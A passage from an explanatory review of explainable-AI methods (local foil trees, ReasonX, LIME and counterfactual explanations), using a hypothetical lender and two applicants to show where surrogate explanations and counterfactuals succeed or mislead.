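Ana, with an income of 38 and savings of 4, ends up in the last leaf. According to the path to that leaf, she is refused because her income is under 40 and her savings are under 10. The tree predicts the right outcome for her, but the reason is doubtful. A neighbour with an income of 39 and savings of 9 also meets both conditions, yet the lender approves the neighbour, whose total is 57.

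For a contrast, Ana needs to compare her leaf with one that predicts approval. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) automates this step. The method takes the model's decision as the fact and another class as the foil. It collects or generates records, has the model classify them, and trains a tree to separate the foil from every other class, giving more weight to records similar to the one being explained. It then finds the leaf containing that record and the closest leaf that predicts the foil, measuring distance by the number of questions between them. It drops the questions that both paths share, merges any about the same feature, and presents the rest as the explanation.

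On Ana's tree, the closest approving leaf is the one for savings of at least 10, because it differs from hers in a single answer. She would be told that she needs 6 more in savings. That would get her the loan, but 2 more would be enough, so the contrast is valid but not minimal. Van der Waa and colleagues recognise that the nearest leaf may cover few records or classify them badly. They suggest favouring more accurate leaves, although this makes the explanations longer.

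They tried the method on three small datasets (iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease) with four types of model each. The explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, compared with the 4 to 13 features in a full list. Fidelity averaged 0.93 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For three of the four diabetes models, some explanations were empty. This can happen when the tree already places the query in the foil class, which leaves no difference to report.

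van der Waa and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations on users, and they always took the model's second most likely class as the foil, which may not be the contrast a person has in mind. Their sample dialogue also seems to have two species the wrong way round. It explains that an iris would need narrower petals to be a versicolor instead of a setosa, but setosas have the narrower petals. A reader who did not know irises would have no reason to doubt it.

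### ReasonX and the smallest change

Counting questions is a crude way to measure closeness, because changing the answer to one question can require a small change to the record or a huge one. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that looks for the smallest change to the record itself. It rewrites every path through a tree as a set of inequalities, then looks for the record closest to the query that satisfies the inequalities of a path to the other outcome. Users can add conditions, for example that age must not go down or that race must stay the same. They can also leave some of the query's features unspecified to get an answer for a group of people.

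For each leaf with the other outcome, ReasonX gives the record in that leaf nearest to the person's own. On the small tree, it would give Ana either an income of 40,000 euros with her present savings or savings of 10,000 euros with her present income. The first option is 2,000 euros away from her present record, and the second is 6,000 euros away.

The tool can also return a contrastive rule, which covers a whole region of records. In one demonstration, a tree predicted that a 61-year-old man earned no more than 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gains between about 5,096 and 5,316 dollars, or above about 7,056 dollars, would have reversed the prediction, but the rules did not cover the amounts in between. A single nearest record would not have shown this gap.

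In that demonstration, the tree was the model being explained, so the answers were exact. When the tree is a surrogate, the answers are exact for the surrogate but may not hold for the original model.

### What a deeper tree gains and costs

For their main surrogate example, State and colleagues trained a black-box XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. A surrogate tree of depth three, with at most three questions per record, made the same prediction as the XGBoost model on 92.1% of the records set aside for testing. They also tried deeper trees.

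| Depth | Fidelity | Contrastive rules per query | Conditions in the rule for the actual outcome | Search time | Predictions reversed by changing only sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.1% | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.17 s | 6.9% |
| 4 | 94.0% | 7.4 | 3.2 | 0.32 s | 5.2% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 14.4 | 4.2 | 0.76 s | 4.8% |

Adding two more levels to the tree reduced its disagreements with the model from 7.9% of records to 5.2%. Most of that improvement came with the fourth level. The extra levels also more than tripled the number of contrastive rules and made each reason longer.

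The last column shows how often a change in recorded sex alone would reverse the surrogate's prediction, which State and colleagues counted to test for discrimination. The three trees gave three different figures, although all of them approximated the same black box, which has only one true figure. The 6.9% partly reflects how shallow its tree is, so a regulator would be wrong to treat it as a finding about the black box alone.

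Another way to raise fidelity is to fit a small tree only to records near the query. On a German credit dataset, this raised fidelity from 76.7% to 95.2%, but ReasonX could then produce a contrast for only 65% of queries. State and colleagues attribute this to neighbourhoods that were too narrow to reach the decision boundary. If every record near Ana's is a refusal, a tree that predicts refusal for everyone matches the lender's decisions perfectly there but contains no approval to compare her with.

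The form of a tree's questions can matter more than its depth. The lender's boundary is sloped, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate it with steps. Even if all figures are in whole thousands, such a tree needs more than 30 questions to reproduce the lender's rule, about twice the limit that Craven and Shavlik set. A tree that can test weighted sums needs three questions, one for the total and two for the exception. ReasonX can handle trees that test weighted sums, although State and colleagues used single-feature questions in their experiments.

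### Why an income of 40 is not enough

According to the small tree, the smallest change that would get Ana a loan is raising her income to 40. But with savings of 4, her total would be 48 and the lender would refuse her again. She needs an income of 42. The search correctly found the closest point at which the tree approves her, but the tree's income threshold is too low for her. An income of 40 would be enough with savings of 5.

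A contrastive explanation taken from a surrogate inherits the surrogate's errors, and high average fidelity only partly prevents this. The search for the smallest change that alters the prediction always leads to the surrogate's decision boundary. Even a good surrogate is likely to place that boundary slightly wrong, so it is especially likely to disagree with the black box there.

ReasonX can estimate the fidelity of a contrastive rule by drawing 10,000 random records from the region the rule covers, submitting them to the black box and counting how many get the predicted outcome. If the contrast is a single record, one query is enough. In the census example, one contrastive rule scored 99.8%, well above the surrogate's overall 92.1%. The estimate is available only if the rule sets limits on every continuous feature and fixes all the others. The random records also don't reflect how features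 occur together in real life, so the score among actual people could be different.

Ana's case shows why it matters what gets checked. The rule that the lender approves applicants with savings of 4 and an income between 40 and 100 is wrong only between 40 and 42, which is 2 parts in 60, so its estimated fidelity would be about 97%. Yet the nearest record, with an income of exactly 40, fails the check. If Ana saw the 97% beside her explanation, it would mislead her despite being correct, because the errors are all at the income she would aim for. With access to the lender's model, an explainer could correct the answer by raising the income step by step until the lender approved it at 42. The answer would then come from the lender's model, with the tree supplying only a starting point.

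State and colleagues also compared ReasonX with DiCE, a tool that looks for contrasts by querying the black box. With no extra conditions, the nearest contrasts from ReasonX were 0.065 away from the query on average at a depth of three, while those from DiCE were at least 0.82 away. But the comparison does not show how many of the ReasonX contrasts changed the black box's decision. Without that number, the distances are hard to interpret, because a contrast that fails to change the decision can be closer than one that works. Ana's false threshold of 40, for example, is closer to her income than the true one of 42.

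Ben would get no contrast. His savings of 16 put him in a leaf that approves, so no path in the tree both fits his figures and ends in refusal. State and colleagues designed ReasonX to return nothing in such cases, though a user can still ask it to explain the tree's own, incorrect prediction. In the census tests with a depth of three, it found contrasts for 93% of queries, close to the surrogate's fidelity of 92.1%. Returning nothing is better than giving a false reason, but it leaves people like Ben, whom the surrogate gets wrong, without an explanation.

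## LIME, a simple model fitted around one case

A surrogate tree fitted to all of a lender's applicants trades accuracy on some for accuracy on others. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for explaining single decisions, avoids this by fitting a new surrogate for each one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any kind of model, because it uses only the black box's outputs. This also makes it pedagogical in the technical sense.

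### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME works in four steps:

1. It makes thousands of variants of the query by changing the features at random.
2. It submits each variant to the black box and records the output, which is either a probability or a 1 or 0 for yes or no.
3. It weights each variant by its closeness to the query.
4. It picks a small number of features and fits a weighted sum of them to the outputs, so that errors on nearby variants count most.

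The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Text and image models often use features that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME describes each input by which words it contains or which patches of the image are visible. It makes variants of the input by deleting words or greying out patches. For a numeric feature such as income, which cannot be removed, it adds random amounts instead.

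Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

Here x is the query, f is the black box and ξ(x) is the explanation. G is the family of surrogates that can serve as explanations, such as all weighted sums, and "argmin" selects the member g with the smallest total in the brackets.

The first term, L, measures how unfaithful g is near the query. LIME takes the squared difference between the two models' outputs on each variant z, multiplies it by that variant's weight, and adds up the results:

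L = sum over all z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance of z from the query x. The width σ determines how quickly the weights shrink with distance, and so how large the neighbourhood is.

The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. For a tree, it could be the depth. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K features and to infinity for more than K. With K at 10, LIME therefore never uses an eleventh feature, however large the error. The error that remains in L after fitting comes partly from this limit and differs from one query to the next. Errors far from the query add little to L because the weights there are close to zero.

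LIME's argmin always returns the best available weighted sum, even when none fits well, and the result looks like any other explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is highly non-linear even near the query. They also mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of visible patches could explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

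"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier, the paper that introduced LIME, tested it on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that were known to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The test checked whether LIME found the right words, but not whether it gave them the right weights. Half of the models were logistic regressions, which are weighted sums passed through a curve, so LIME's explanations, which are also weighted sums, should suit them well.

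### A straight line for Ana and for Ben

The imaginary lender answers only yes or no, which LIME records as 1 or 0. If a variant's influence falls with distance from the applicant along a bell curve, which is the same for income and savings, and there are enough variants to make chance negligible, the lender's rule determines the fitted weights. In this table, the spread is the bell curve's standard deviation in thousands of euros, and each weight is the change in the surrogate's output per extra 1,000 euros.

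| Applicant | Spread | Weight on income | Weight on savings | Surrogate's output for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | +0.06 | +0.12 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 2 | +0.09 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Ben | 10 | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.38 |

Ana's explanation correctly shows that more income or savings would help her, and that savings count twice as much as income in the lender's rule. It is less reliable about how much she needs. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as approval, the surrogate approves her at an income of about 43.3, but the lender would approve her at 42.

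With the narrow spread, Ben's explanation also correctly points towards more income or less savings. With the wide spread, the weight on savings turns positive, so Ben might conclude that he should save more, although the lender refuses everyone with his income whose savings are above 15. Only the size of the neighbourhood differs between the two rows.

A narrower neighbourhood does not always solve the problem, because sometimes no straight line fits. Suppose the lender approves one applicant with an income of 31 and savings of 25, and another with an income of 20 and savings of 15. The lender refuses an applicant halfway between them, with an income of 25.5 and savings of 20, because the exception applies.

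A linear rule gives each applicant a score, a × income + b × savings, and approves those who score at least c, where a, b and c are fixed numbers. The halfway applicant's score is the average of the other two applicants' scores, so if both of those are at least c, the average is too. Any linear rule that approves the first two applicants must therefore approve the halfway applicant, so no choice of a, b and c reproduces all three decisions.

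Ben is in the same position, but between two applicants who are much closer to him. The lender approves one with an income of 26 and savings of 15, and another with an income of 30 and savings of 17. It refuses Ben, who is exactly halfway between them with 28 and 16. Any linear rule must therefore be wrong about at least one of the three, although the other two differ from Ben by only 2,000 euros in income and 1,000 in savings.

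Within 1,500 euros of Ben, a line can separate approvals from refusals exactly, because the only boundary there is the savings limit of 15. But that line would not show that a slightly higher income would also get him the loan. Within 900 euros there are only refusals, so every weight in the explanation would be zero.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

An explanation's meaning therefore depends on the neighbourhood, as *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) points out. Two explanations of the same refusal can disagree and both be accurate, because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. An applicant who sees only the weights cannot tell which neighbourhood they describe.

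Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, compare the choice to giving directions to a driver who wants to go north. For a short trip, pointing north is enough. On a longer trip, a road that starts out heading north may double back, and on a very long one the driver may do best to ignore the compass and find the nearest motorway.

In an appendix, they fit straight lines to a wavy curve at the same point but over different ranges. Some slope upwards and others downwards. They then consider a person who wants to lower their score to −10, which an input of 2.15 would achieve. The line that fits the curve most closely at the original point gives an input of −2.5, but the real score there is 91.5. Two other lines are flat, which implies that no input would work. A fourth gives an input where the score is at a peak.

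The curve is made up, but LIME's default settings have the same problem. The default width is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, or about 2.9 for a credit dataset with 15 features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this too large to be truly local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that a good width is especially hard to find when there are many features.

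The variants can also be unrealistic, because random changes ignore how features depend on each other. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added bell-curve noise to five numerical features from US census records, and about 73% of the resulting records were impossible. Most of these had negative capital gains or losses. When both figures start at zero, the noise makes at least one negative three times out of four.

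LIME's own sampling did much better on a different set of six features that excluded capital gains and losses. Only 0.2% of its variants were impossible, but a detector of unusual records flagged 36% of all its variants, compared with 10% of real people's records. Burger does not regard unusual variants as wrong in themselves, since someone may want to know how a model treats unlikely cases. They become a problem when an explanation of how the model treats real applicants depends on its outputs for people who could hardly exist.

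### Fidelity close to the query

Burger also found that a surrogate's fidelity score depends heavily on where one measures it, so a good score may not rule out a bad fit. The experiment used a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger chose 50 points on the network's decision boundary and fitted a simple surrogate around each one, using 3,000 random variants. Burger then compared the surrogate's probabilities with the network's on another 4,500 variants.

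| Distance from the query | Share of variants | Average squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogates were about twice as inaccurate near the query as the overall score suggests. At the query itself, their probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. Distant variants, which are more numerous and easier to get right, dominate the overall score. Compared with a constant guess, the surrogates reduced the squared disagreement by 74% on average across the neighbourhood, but by only 26% near the query.

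All 50 points were on the boundary, where the model is hardest for a simple surrogate to approximate, so the gap would probably be smaller for an applicant the model refuses by a wide margin. But people who narrowly miss out, as Ana did, have good reason to ask what would have changed the decision. Burger also fitted these surrogates directly instead of using LIME, so the figures illustrate a risk of local surrogates in general and do not measure LIME's error.

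Even with a good score, LIME can give different weights for the same person each time it is run, because it draws its variants at random. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict from census records whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars, then explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times. LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than those of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. Patel ran each method at its own settings rather than with equal computing budgets, so the ratio could change with more variants.

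Patel also tried six ways of replacing exact ages with broad age bands, without changing the model. In four of the six, LIME's weight for age moved no more than it did when Patel reran LIME with nothing changed. Someone who compared one explanation from before the banding with one from after it could easily mistake random variation for an effect. The score for how well LIME's surrogate fitted stayed almost constant even when the weights moved, so it could not be used to detect these changes.

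Burger reports a similar result for 250 people in the census data, first fitting LIME's surrogate to real records similar to each person's. Drawing a second sample from the same records changed the most important feature for 8% of people. Shuffling the values between records, which breaks the links between features, changed it for 20%. Yet the surrogates disagreed with the model by practically the same amount in every version.

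With LIME's own way of generating variants, the top feature differed from the one found with the first set for 90% of people, and the disagreement with the model was more than twice as large. The 90% does not measure how much LIME varies from run to run. LIME's variants are more spread out than the real records and also combine features differently, and Burger could not separate the effects of these two differences. Still, the main reason an applicant gets for the same decision would depend on how the variants were generated, which people don't normally mention.

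### Closer fits

A straight line can't follow a bent boundary, so Shrestha and colleagues replaced LIME's weighted sum with a piecewise linear model, in which a feature's weight can change at a threshold. Such a model could show that savings help Ben up to 15 and hurt him above that. They also drew variants directly from the area around the query, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant variants less weight.

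The tests covered five datasets, three kinds of black box and six neighbourhood widths. On average, the method's error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same close sampling but keeps the straight line. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME came from better sampling rather than from the bends.

On the credit data, with a random forest as the black box and LIME's default width, the typical error in the predicted probability was 0.32 for LIME, 0.15 for LEMON and 0.09 for the piecewise model. The piecewise model is more faithful, but readers have to follow thresholds and combinations as well as weights. Shrestha and colleagues think piecewise models are about as easy to interpret as linear ones, but they measured only the errors.

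Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically misses the black box's output for the case it is explaining. For Ben, the lender's model outputs 0, but LIME's surrogate gives about 0.4. The paper's method also uses a weighted sum, but requires it to match the model's output for that case exactly. For example, a loan rate of 8% could consist of 11 percentage points for a short credit history minus 3 for low debt. An applicant can at least check that these add up to the rate on offer.

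Koriche and colleagues judge an explanation by taking everyone with the same weighted sum as the applicant and checking how often the model decides differently for them. If this happens 2% of the time, the applicant knows how common exceptions to the explanation are. The researchers' own explanations consistently did better than LIME's on this measure. LIME sometimes had a lower average error across the neighbourhood, which they attribute to LIME not having to be right about the case being explained.

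Methods that explain image classifiers through gradients face a similar trade-off. The raw gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to each pixel, often looks too grainy to interpret, so some methods smooth it, for example by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. LIME does something close to this, because the slopes of a linear model fitted to variants drawn from a normal distribution equal the average gradient across those variants, as long as the model uses every feature.

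Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the real network and those of the smoother function that a method in effect explains. That function is usually inaccessible, so they estimate the gap from how much the method raises or lowers the amount of fine detail. On one network, the raw gradient had a detail score of 0.390. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies, reduced this to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. DeepLift, another popular method, did not smooth the gradient and scored 0.394, with a gap of 0.005.

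They then trained a network with smoother internal units. Its raw gradient scored only 0.202 and had no gap, because it involved no later smoothing. This suggests simplifying the model instead of the explanation, although only whoever trains the model can do that. The estimate also measures only a change in the amount of detail, which is not quite the same as how much a method misleads people.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still predict real outcomes less well than the model does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to all of its predictions. The surrogate captured 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. TREPAN's trees, by contrast,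 predicted better than trees learned directly from the data.

Eshbaugh's surrogate covers everyone, so the result does not show that LIME has the same weakness near a single case. The surrogate may still describe the network's typical behaviour well, but it does not explain why the network beats a simple formula, because the 8% it missed included the network's advantage.

### Are local approximations explanations?

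Mittelstadt and colleagues object to giving surrogates like LIME's to the people a decision affects. They see such a surrogate as a scientific model, a tool for producing explanations rather than an explanation in itself. An expert can use it to test "what if" cases and build an explanation from the results. To do this safely, the expert has to know where the surrogate matches the black box, where it fails and where it is untested. A refused applicant who receives a list of weights knows none of this, and they argue that the surrogate is at best incomprehensible to that person and at worst misleading.

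They also argue that a single weight per feature is often the wrong kind of explanation. Suppose someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has three wings would not change the person's mind, since it could have lost one, but two wings would suggest a fly. The person would believe it was a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. No fixed weights for legs and wings can represent this reasoning. The lender's exception has the same form, because high savings count against an applicant only if their income is low.

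A weight also depends on a comparison that the applicant never sees. To measure how much someone's salary contributed to a refusal, the explainer has to compare it with some other salary, and it is unclear which. With images, the usual comparison is a greyed-out patch, which makes parts of the picture that were already grey seem unimportant.

The best reply is that every readable explanation of a complicated model leaves something out, and a local surrogate may leave out less of what matters to the applicant. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a surrogate can be more faithful without becoming more complicated if it covers a smaller area. Ana can also see from her two weights how savings trade off against income, which a single changed record would not show. Wachter and colleagues favour counterfactuals but accept that counterfactuals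 are no substitute for a local line when a person wants the information the line gives.

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to be entirely true to help someone understand, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023). The traditional view is that only true explanations provide understanding, while other views allow some of the information to be false. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) notes that some philosophers of science accept approximations and idealisations as sources of understanding, but that most surrogates in use come without rigorous assurances.

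To provide some assurance, Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested estimating how faithful each explanation is on the variants used to fit it and showing the user the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that approximations can be extremely useful to people who understand their limits. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about who receives the explanation and what comes with it.

There is a good case for giving local surrogates to experts. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations could do this without accurate weights, because they only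 had to draw attention to the snow and the students knew what that implied.

Ben needs more than that, because he might act on the sign and size of a weight. A faithfulness score would give him limited protection, since Burger's scores were too favourable near the query and Patel's hardly changed when the weights changed. Testing the advice itself would be more useful. If the explainer submits Ben's record with savings of 17, the lender refuses it, which reveals the wide surrogate's mistake before Ben starts saving.

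## Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation comes from queries like the one that tests whether saving more would help Ben. It states a change that would reverse the decision, but does not describe the model itself.

Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 that companies give people counterfactual explanations after automated decisions. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Edwards and Veale's sensitivity-based explanations work the same way. David Martens and Foster Provost had also looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website "adult", but their method could only delete words. Wachter and colleagues added a general search method that also handles numbers, and an argument about what explanations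 are for.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell judge an explanation by what the person can do with it. It should help them understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result from the same model later. They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. They also argue that European data protection law offered little support for any of the aims, though the EU's highest court did not rule on what the law requires until 2025. They therefore wanted companies to go further and offer "unconditional" counterfactuals, after favourable decisions as well as refusals, and whether or not a human was involved in the decision.

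The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. On one account, you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that a fact explains a belief if the person would not hold the belief without that fact. The belief can still be baseless. A person may trust a colleague for being a Capricorn, in which case the star sign explains the trust. Similarly, a counterfactual can correctly explain why the lender refused Ana without establishing whether she would have repaid.

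### How the search works

Let x be the query, f(x) the model's score for it, and y′ the score the person wants. The search looks for the record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the new record's score is from the target, and the distance d measures how far the new record is from the original. λ determines how heavily a missed target counts compared with a large change.

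Suppose the lender's program computes Ana's total of 46 before comparing it with 50, and the search can change only her income, at a cost of 0.1 per 1,000 euros. For an increase of δ thousand euros, the sum is

λ(δ − 4)² + δ/10

and it is smallest at δ = 4 − 0.05/λ. With λ at 0.05, the best increase is 3. At 0.5 it is 3.9, and at 5 it is 3.99. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem again and again, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. When a decision depends on a threshold, "close enough" may fall short. With 3.99 more in income Ana has a total of 49.99, and the lender still refuses her. Whoever runs the search has to aim slightly past the threshold and then submit the result to the model.

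The search can also get stuck at a record that no small step improves. To reduce this risk, Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random records and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative answers.

For the distance, they add up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁|/MAD₁ + … + |xₙ − x′ₙ|/MADₙ

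The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. If five applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 35, 45 and 200, the median is 35, and the incomes differ from it by 15, 5, 0, 10 and 165. The median of those differences is 10, so the MAD is 10, and it would be the same if the richest applicant earned 2,000. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less in a feature that varies more between people.

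Adding up the scaled changes without squaring them tends to concentrate them in a few features, which makes the answer easier to read. If the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for savings, Ana's closest counterfactual raises her income by 4, a distance of 0.4. Raising income by 2 and savings by 1 would give a distance of 0.7. If the search squared the scaled changes before adding them, its best answer would raise income by about 3.4 and savings by about 0.3, so Ana would have to change two features instead of one to get the same loan.

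Wachter and colleagues describe their method as explaining "without opening the black box". This is true for the person who receives the explanation, but whoever computes it usually needs more access. The method's search follows the network's gradients, which come from its internal structure. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) adds that the MADs come from the training data, so nobody can calculate them from a prediction interface alone. An outsider can still find a valid counterfactual by trial and error, but cannot tell whether it is the nearest one by the company's measure.

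### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. For five students, they asked what would have to be different for the model to predict a score of exactly 0, which is average. This table compares the answers under an unscaled squared distance and under the MAD distance.

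| Student | Predicted score | Race | Grade average | Exam score | Answer, plain distance | Answer, MAD distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | white | 3.1 | 39.0 | grades 1.5, exam 38.4 | exam 34.0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | white | 3.7 | 48.0 | grades −1.6, exam 45.9 | exam 32.4 |
| 3 | −0.77 | black | 3.3 | 28.0 | grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white | exam 33.5, white |
| 4 | −0.83 | black | 2.4 | 28.5 | grades 4.8, exam 29.4, white | exam 35.8, white |
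| 5 | −0.57 | white | 2.7 | 18.3 | grades 8.4, exam 20.6 | exam 34.9 |

The plain distance produces nonsensical values, such as a grade average of −1.6, because it treats a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score, although grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. The search also gave students a race of 0.3 or −1.0 until Wachter and colleagues ran it once with race fixed at 0 (white) and once at 1 (black), and kept the closer answer. Under the MAD distance, the grade average no longer changes, and each answer can be stated in one sentence.

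The counterfactuals for students 3 and 4 include changing their race to white. Nobody can act on that change, but its inclusion is evidence that the model treats black students worse, and so a reason to contest the decision. The counterfactuals for the white students do not mention race, although they come from the same model. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

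Even the evidence for students 3 and 4 was partly luck. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) notes that only 6% of the people in the dataset identified as black, so the distance heavily penalised any change of race. If the model had been slightly less biased, changing the exam score alone might always have given a smaller distance, and the bias might never have shown up. If 94% of records have the value 0 for race, the median and the MAD are both 0, and the formula, taken literally, divides by zero and makes the distance for any change of race infinite. Since the published answers do change race, the search must have used a different weight for it. The same problem would arise with any feature that has the same value in more than half of the records, such as savings among people who mostly have none.

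The second example was a network that estimates the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5, keeping each variable within the range found in the data. One woman would have scored 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3, another with an insulin level of 169.5, and a third with a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These answers are short and personal, even though the model is hard to summarise. But if a clinic treated everyone above 0.5 as high-risk, a woman whose score fell to 0.51 would still be in that group.

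### The nearest change for Ana and for Ben

Ana and Ben each have two simple ways to get the loan, and which way is nearer depends on the MADs. Suppose the MAD of income is 10 and the MAD of savings is either 2 or 8.

| Applicant | Change | Cost if the savings MAD is 2 | Cost if the savings MAD is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | income +4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ana | savings +2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | income +2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
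| Ben | savings −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

With a savings MAD of 2, the nearest counterfactual for both Ana and Ben is to earn more. With a savings MAD of 8, Ana's is to save more and Ben's is to save less. The lender's rule is the same in both cases, and only the distance measure has changed. A lender could change it just by computing the MADs over the whole population instead of over its own applicants, and neither Ana nor Ben could tell.

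All four answers are exactly right about the lender's model. They use no surrogate, so they avoid the errors that the small tree and LIME produced in Ana's income threshold. The main strength of counterfactuals is that a valid one has no approximation error at the point it describes.

It also describes only that point. Suppose an applicant has an income of 21 and savings of 14. The total is 49, so the lender refuses, and a valid counterfactual is that savings of 14.5 would have led to approval. A cautious applicant might save a little extra and reapply with 16. That raises the total to 53, but the exception now applies, so the lender refuses again even though the explanation was true.

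Ben can't learn about the exception from his two answers either. They tell him that the lender would approve an income of 30 with savings of 16, or an income of 28 with savings of 15. Both facts fit the exception, but they also fit rules the lender doesn't use, such as approving anyone whose income minus twice their savings is at least −2. That rule would refuse somebody with an income of 30 and savings of 20, whom the real lender approves. Ben can therefore get his loan without learning that the lender refuses people for combining high savings with a low income. This may be enough if he only wants to change the outcome, but it helps him much less to understand the decision and hardly at all to contest it, because he doesn't know there is an odd rule to object to.

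### Choosing an answer that a person can use

Ana has more than two valid answers. Any mixture of extra income and savings that adds 4 to her total would do, so someone has to choose which to show her. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit laws have long required lenders to give. Both highlight some features and withhold others, and Barocas and colleagues argue that both are far more complex and subjective than they appear. The choice can also serve the company. For example, a bank that sells savings accounts has a motive to prefer a distance measure that makes saving look like the easy option.

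Wachter and colleagues accept that one counterfactual can be too narrow, particularly if it concerns something the person cannot change, so they suggest offering several. DiCE, the tool that State and colleagues compared with ReasonX, searches for a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* also looks for varied answers, but it leaves out redundant ones. If changing the exam score is both necessary and sufficient to change the decision, it adds no answers that change the exam score and the grade average together. Two answers are enough for Ana because all the others are mixtures of them. With hundreds of features, a short list can cover only a few of the possible ways to change the decision, so the company still decides which ones people see. Aïvodji and colleagues found that each extra answer also makes the model easier to copy.

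A harder problem is that the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how much any one person can change. Age varies widely across a population, and nobody can reduce it. An extra 4,000 euros a year may be a routine pay rise for one applicant and out of reach for another who lives on a disability pension. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a first choice that others should refine for the person and the task, and they mention people's capabilities as one consideration. Barring the search from changing features that people cannot alter is an obvious refinement, but in the law-school example it would have removed the only sign of racial bias. One search can't both show the role of race to a person who wants to contest a decision and leave race out for a person who wants to do better next time. A company could run two searches and label each with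 its purpose.

A counterfactual may also stop being valid if the model changes. The smallest sufficient change brings Ana's total to exactly 50, the lender's threshold. If the lender raises the threshold to 51 while she works towards that total, she will be refused again even though she made every change the explanation listed. Wachter and colleagues promise only what would happen under the current model. A lender could protect her by honouring its old answer for a fixed period, or by giving her a target with some margin. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Artelt and colleagues that counterfactuals which resemble real records are usually more robust. However, they tend to lie further from the original record, so reaching them takes the applicant more effort.

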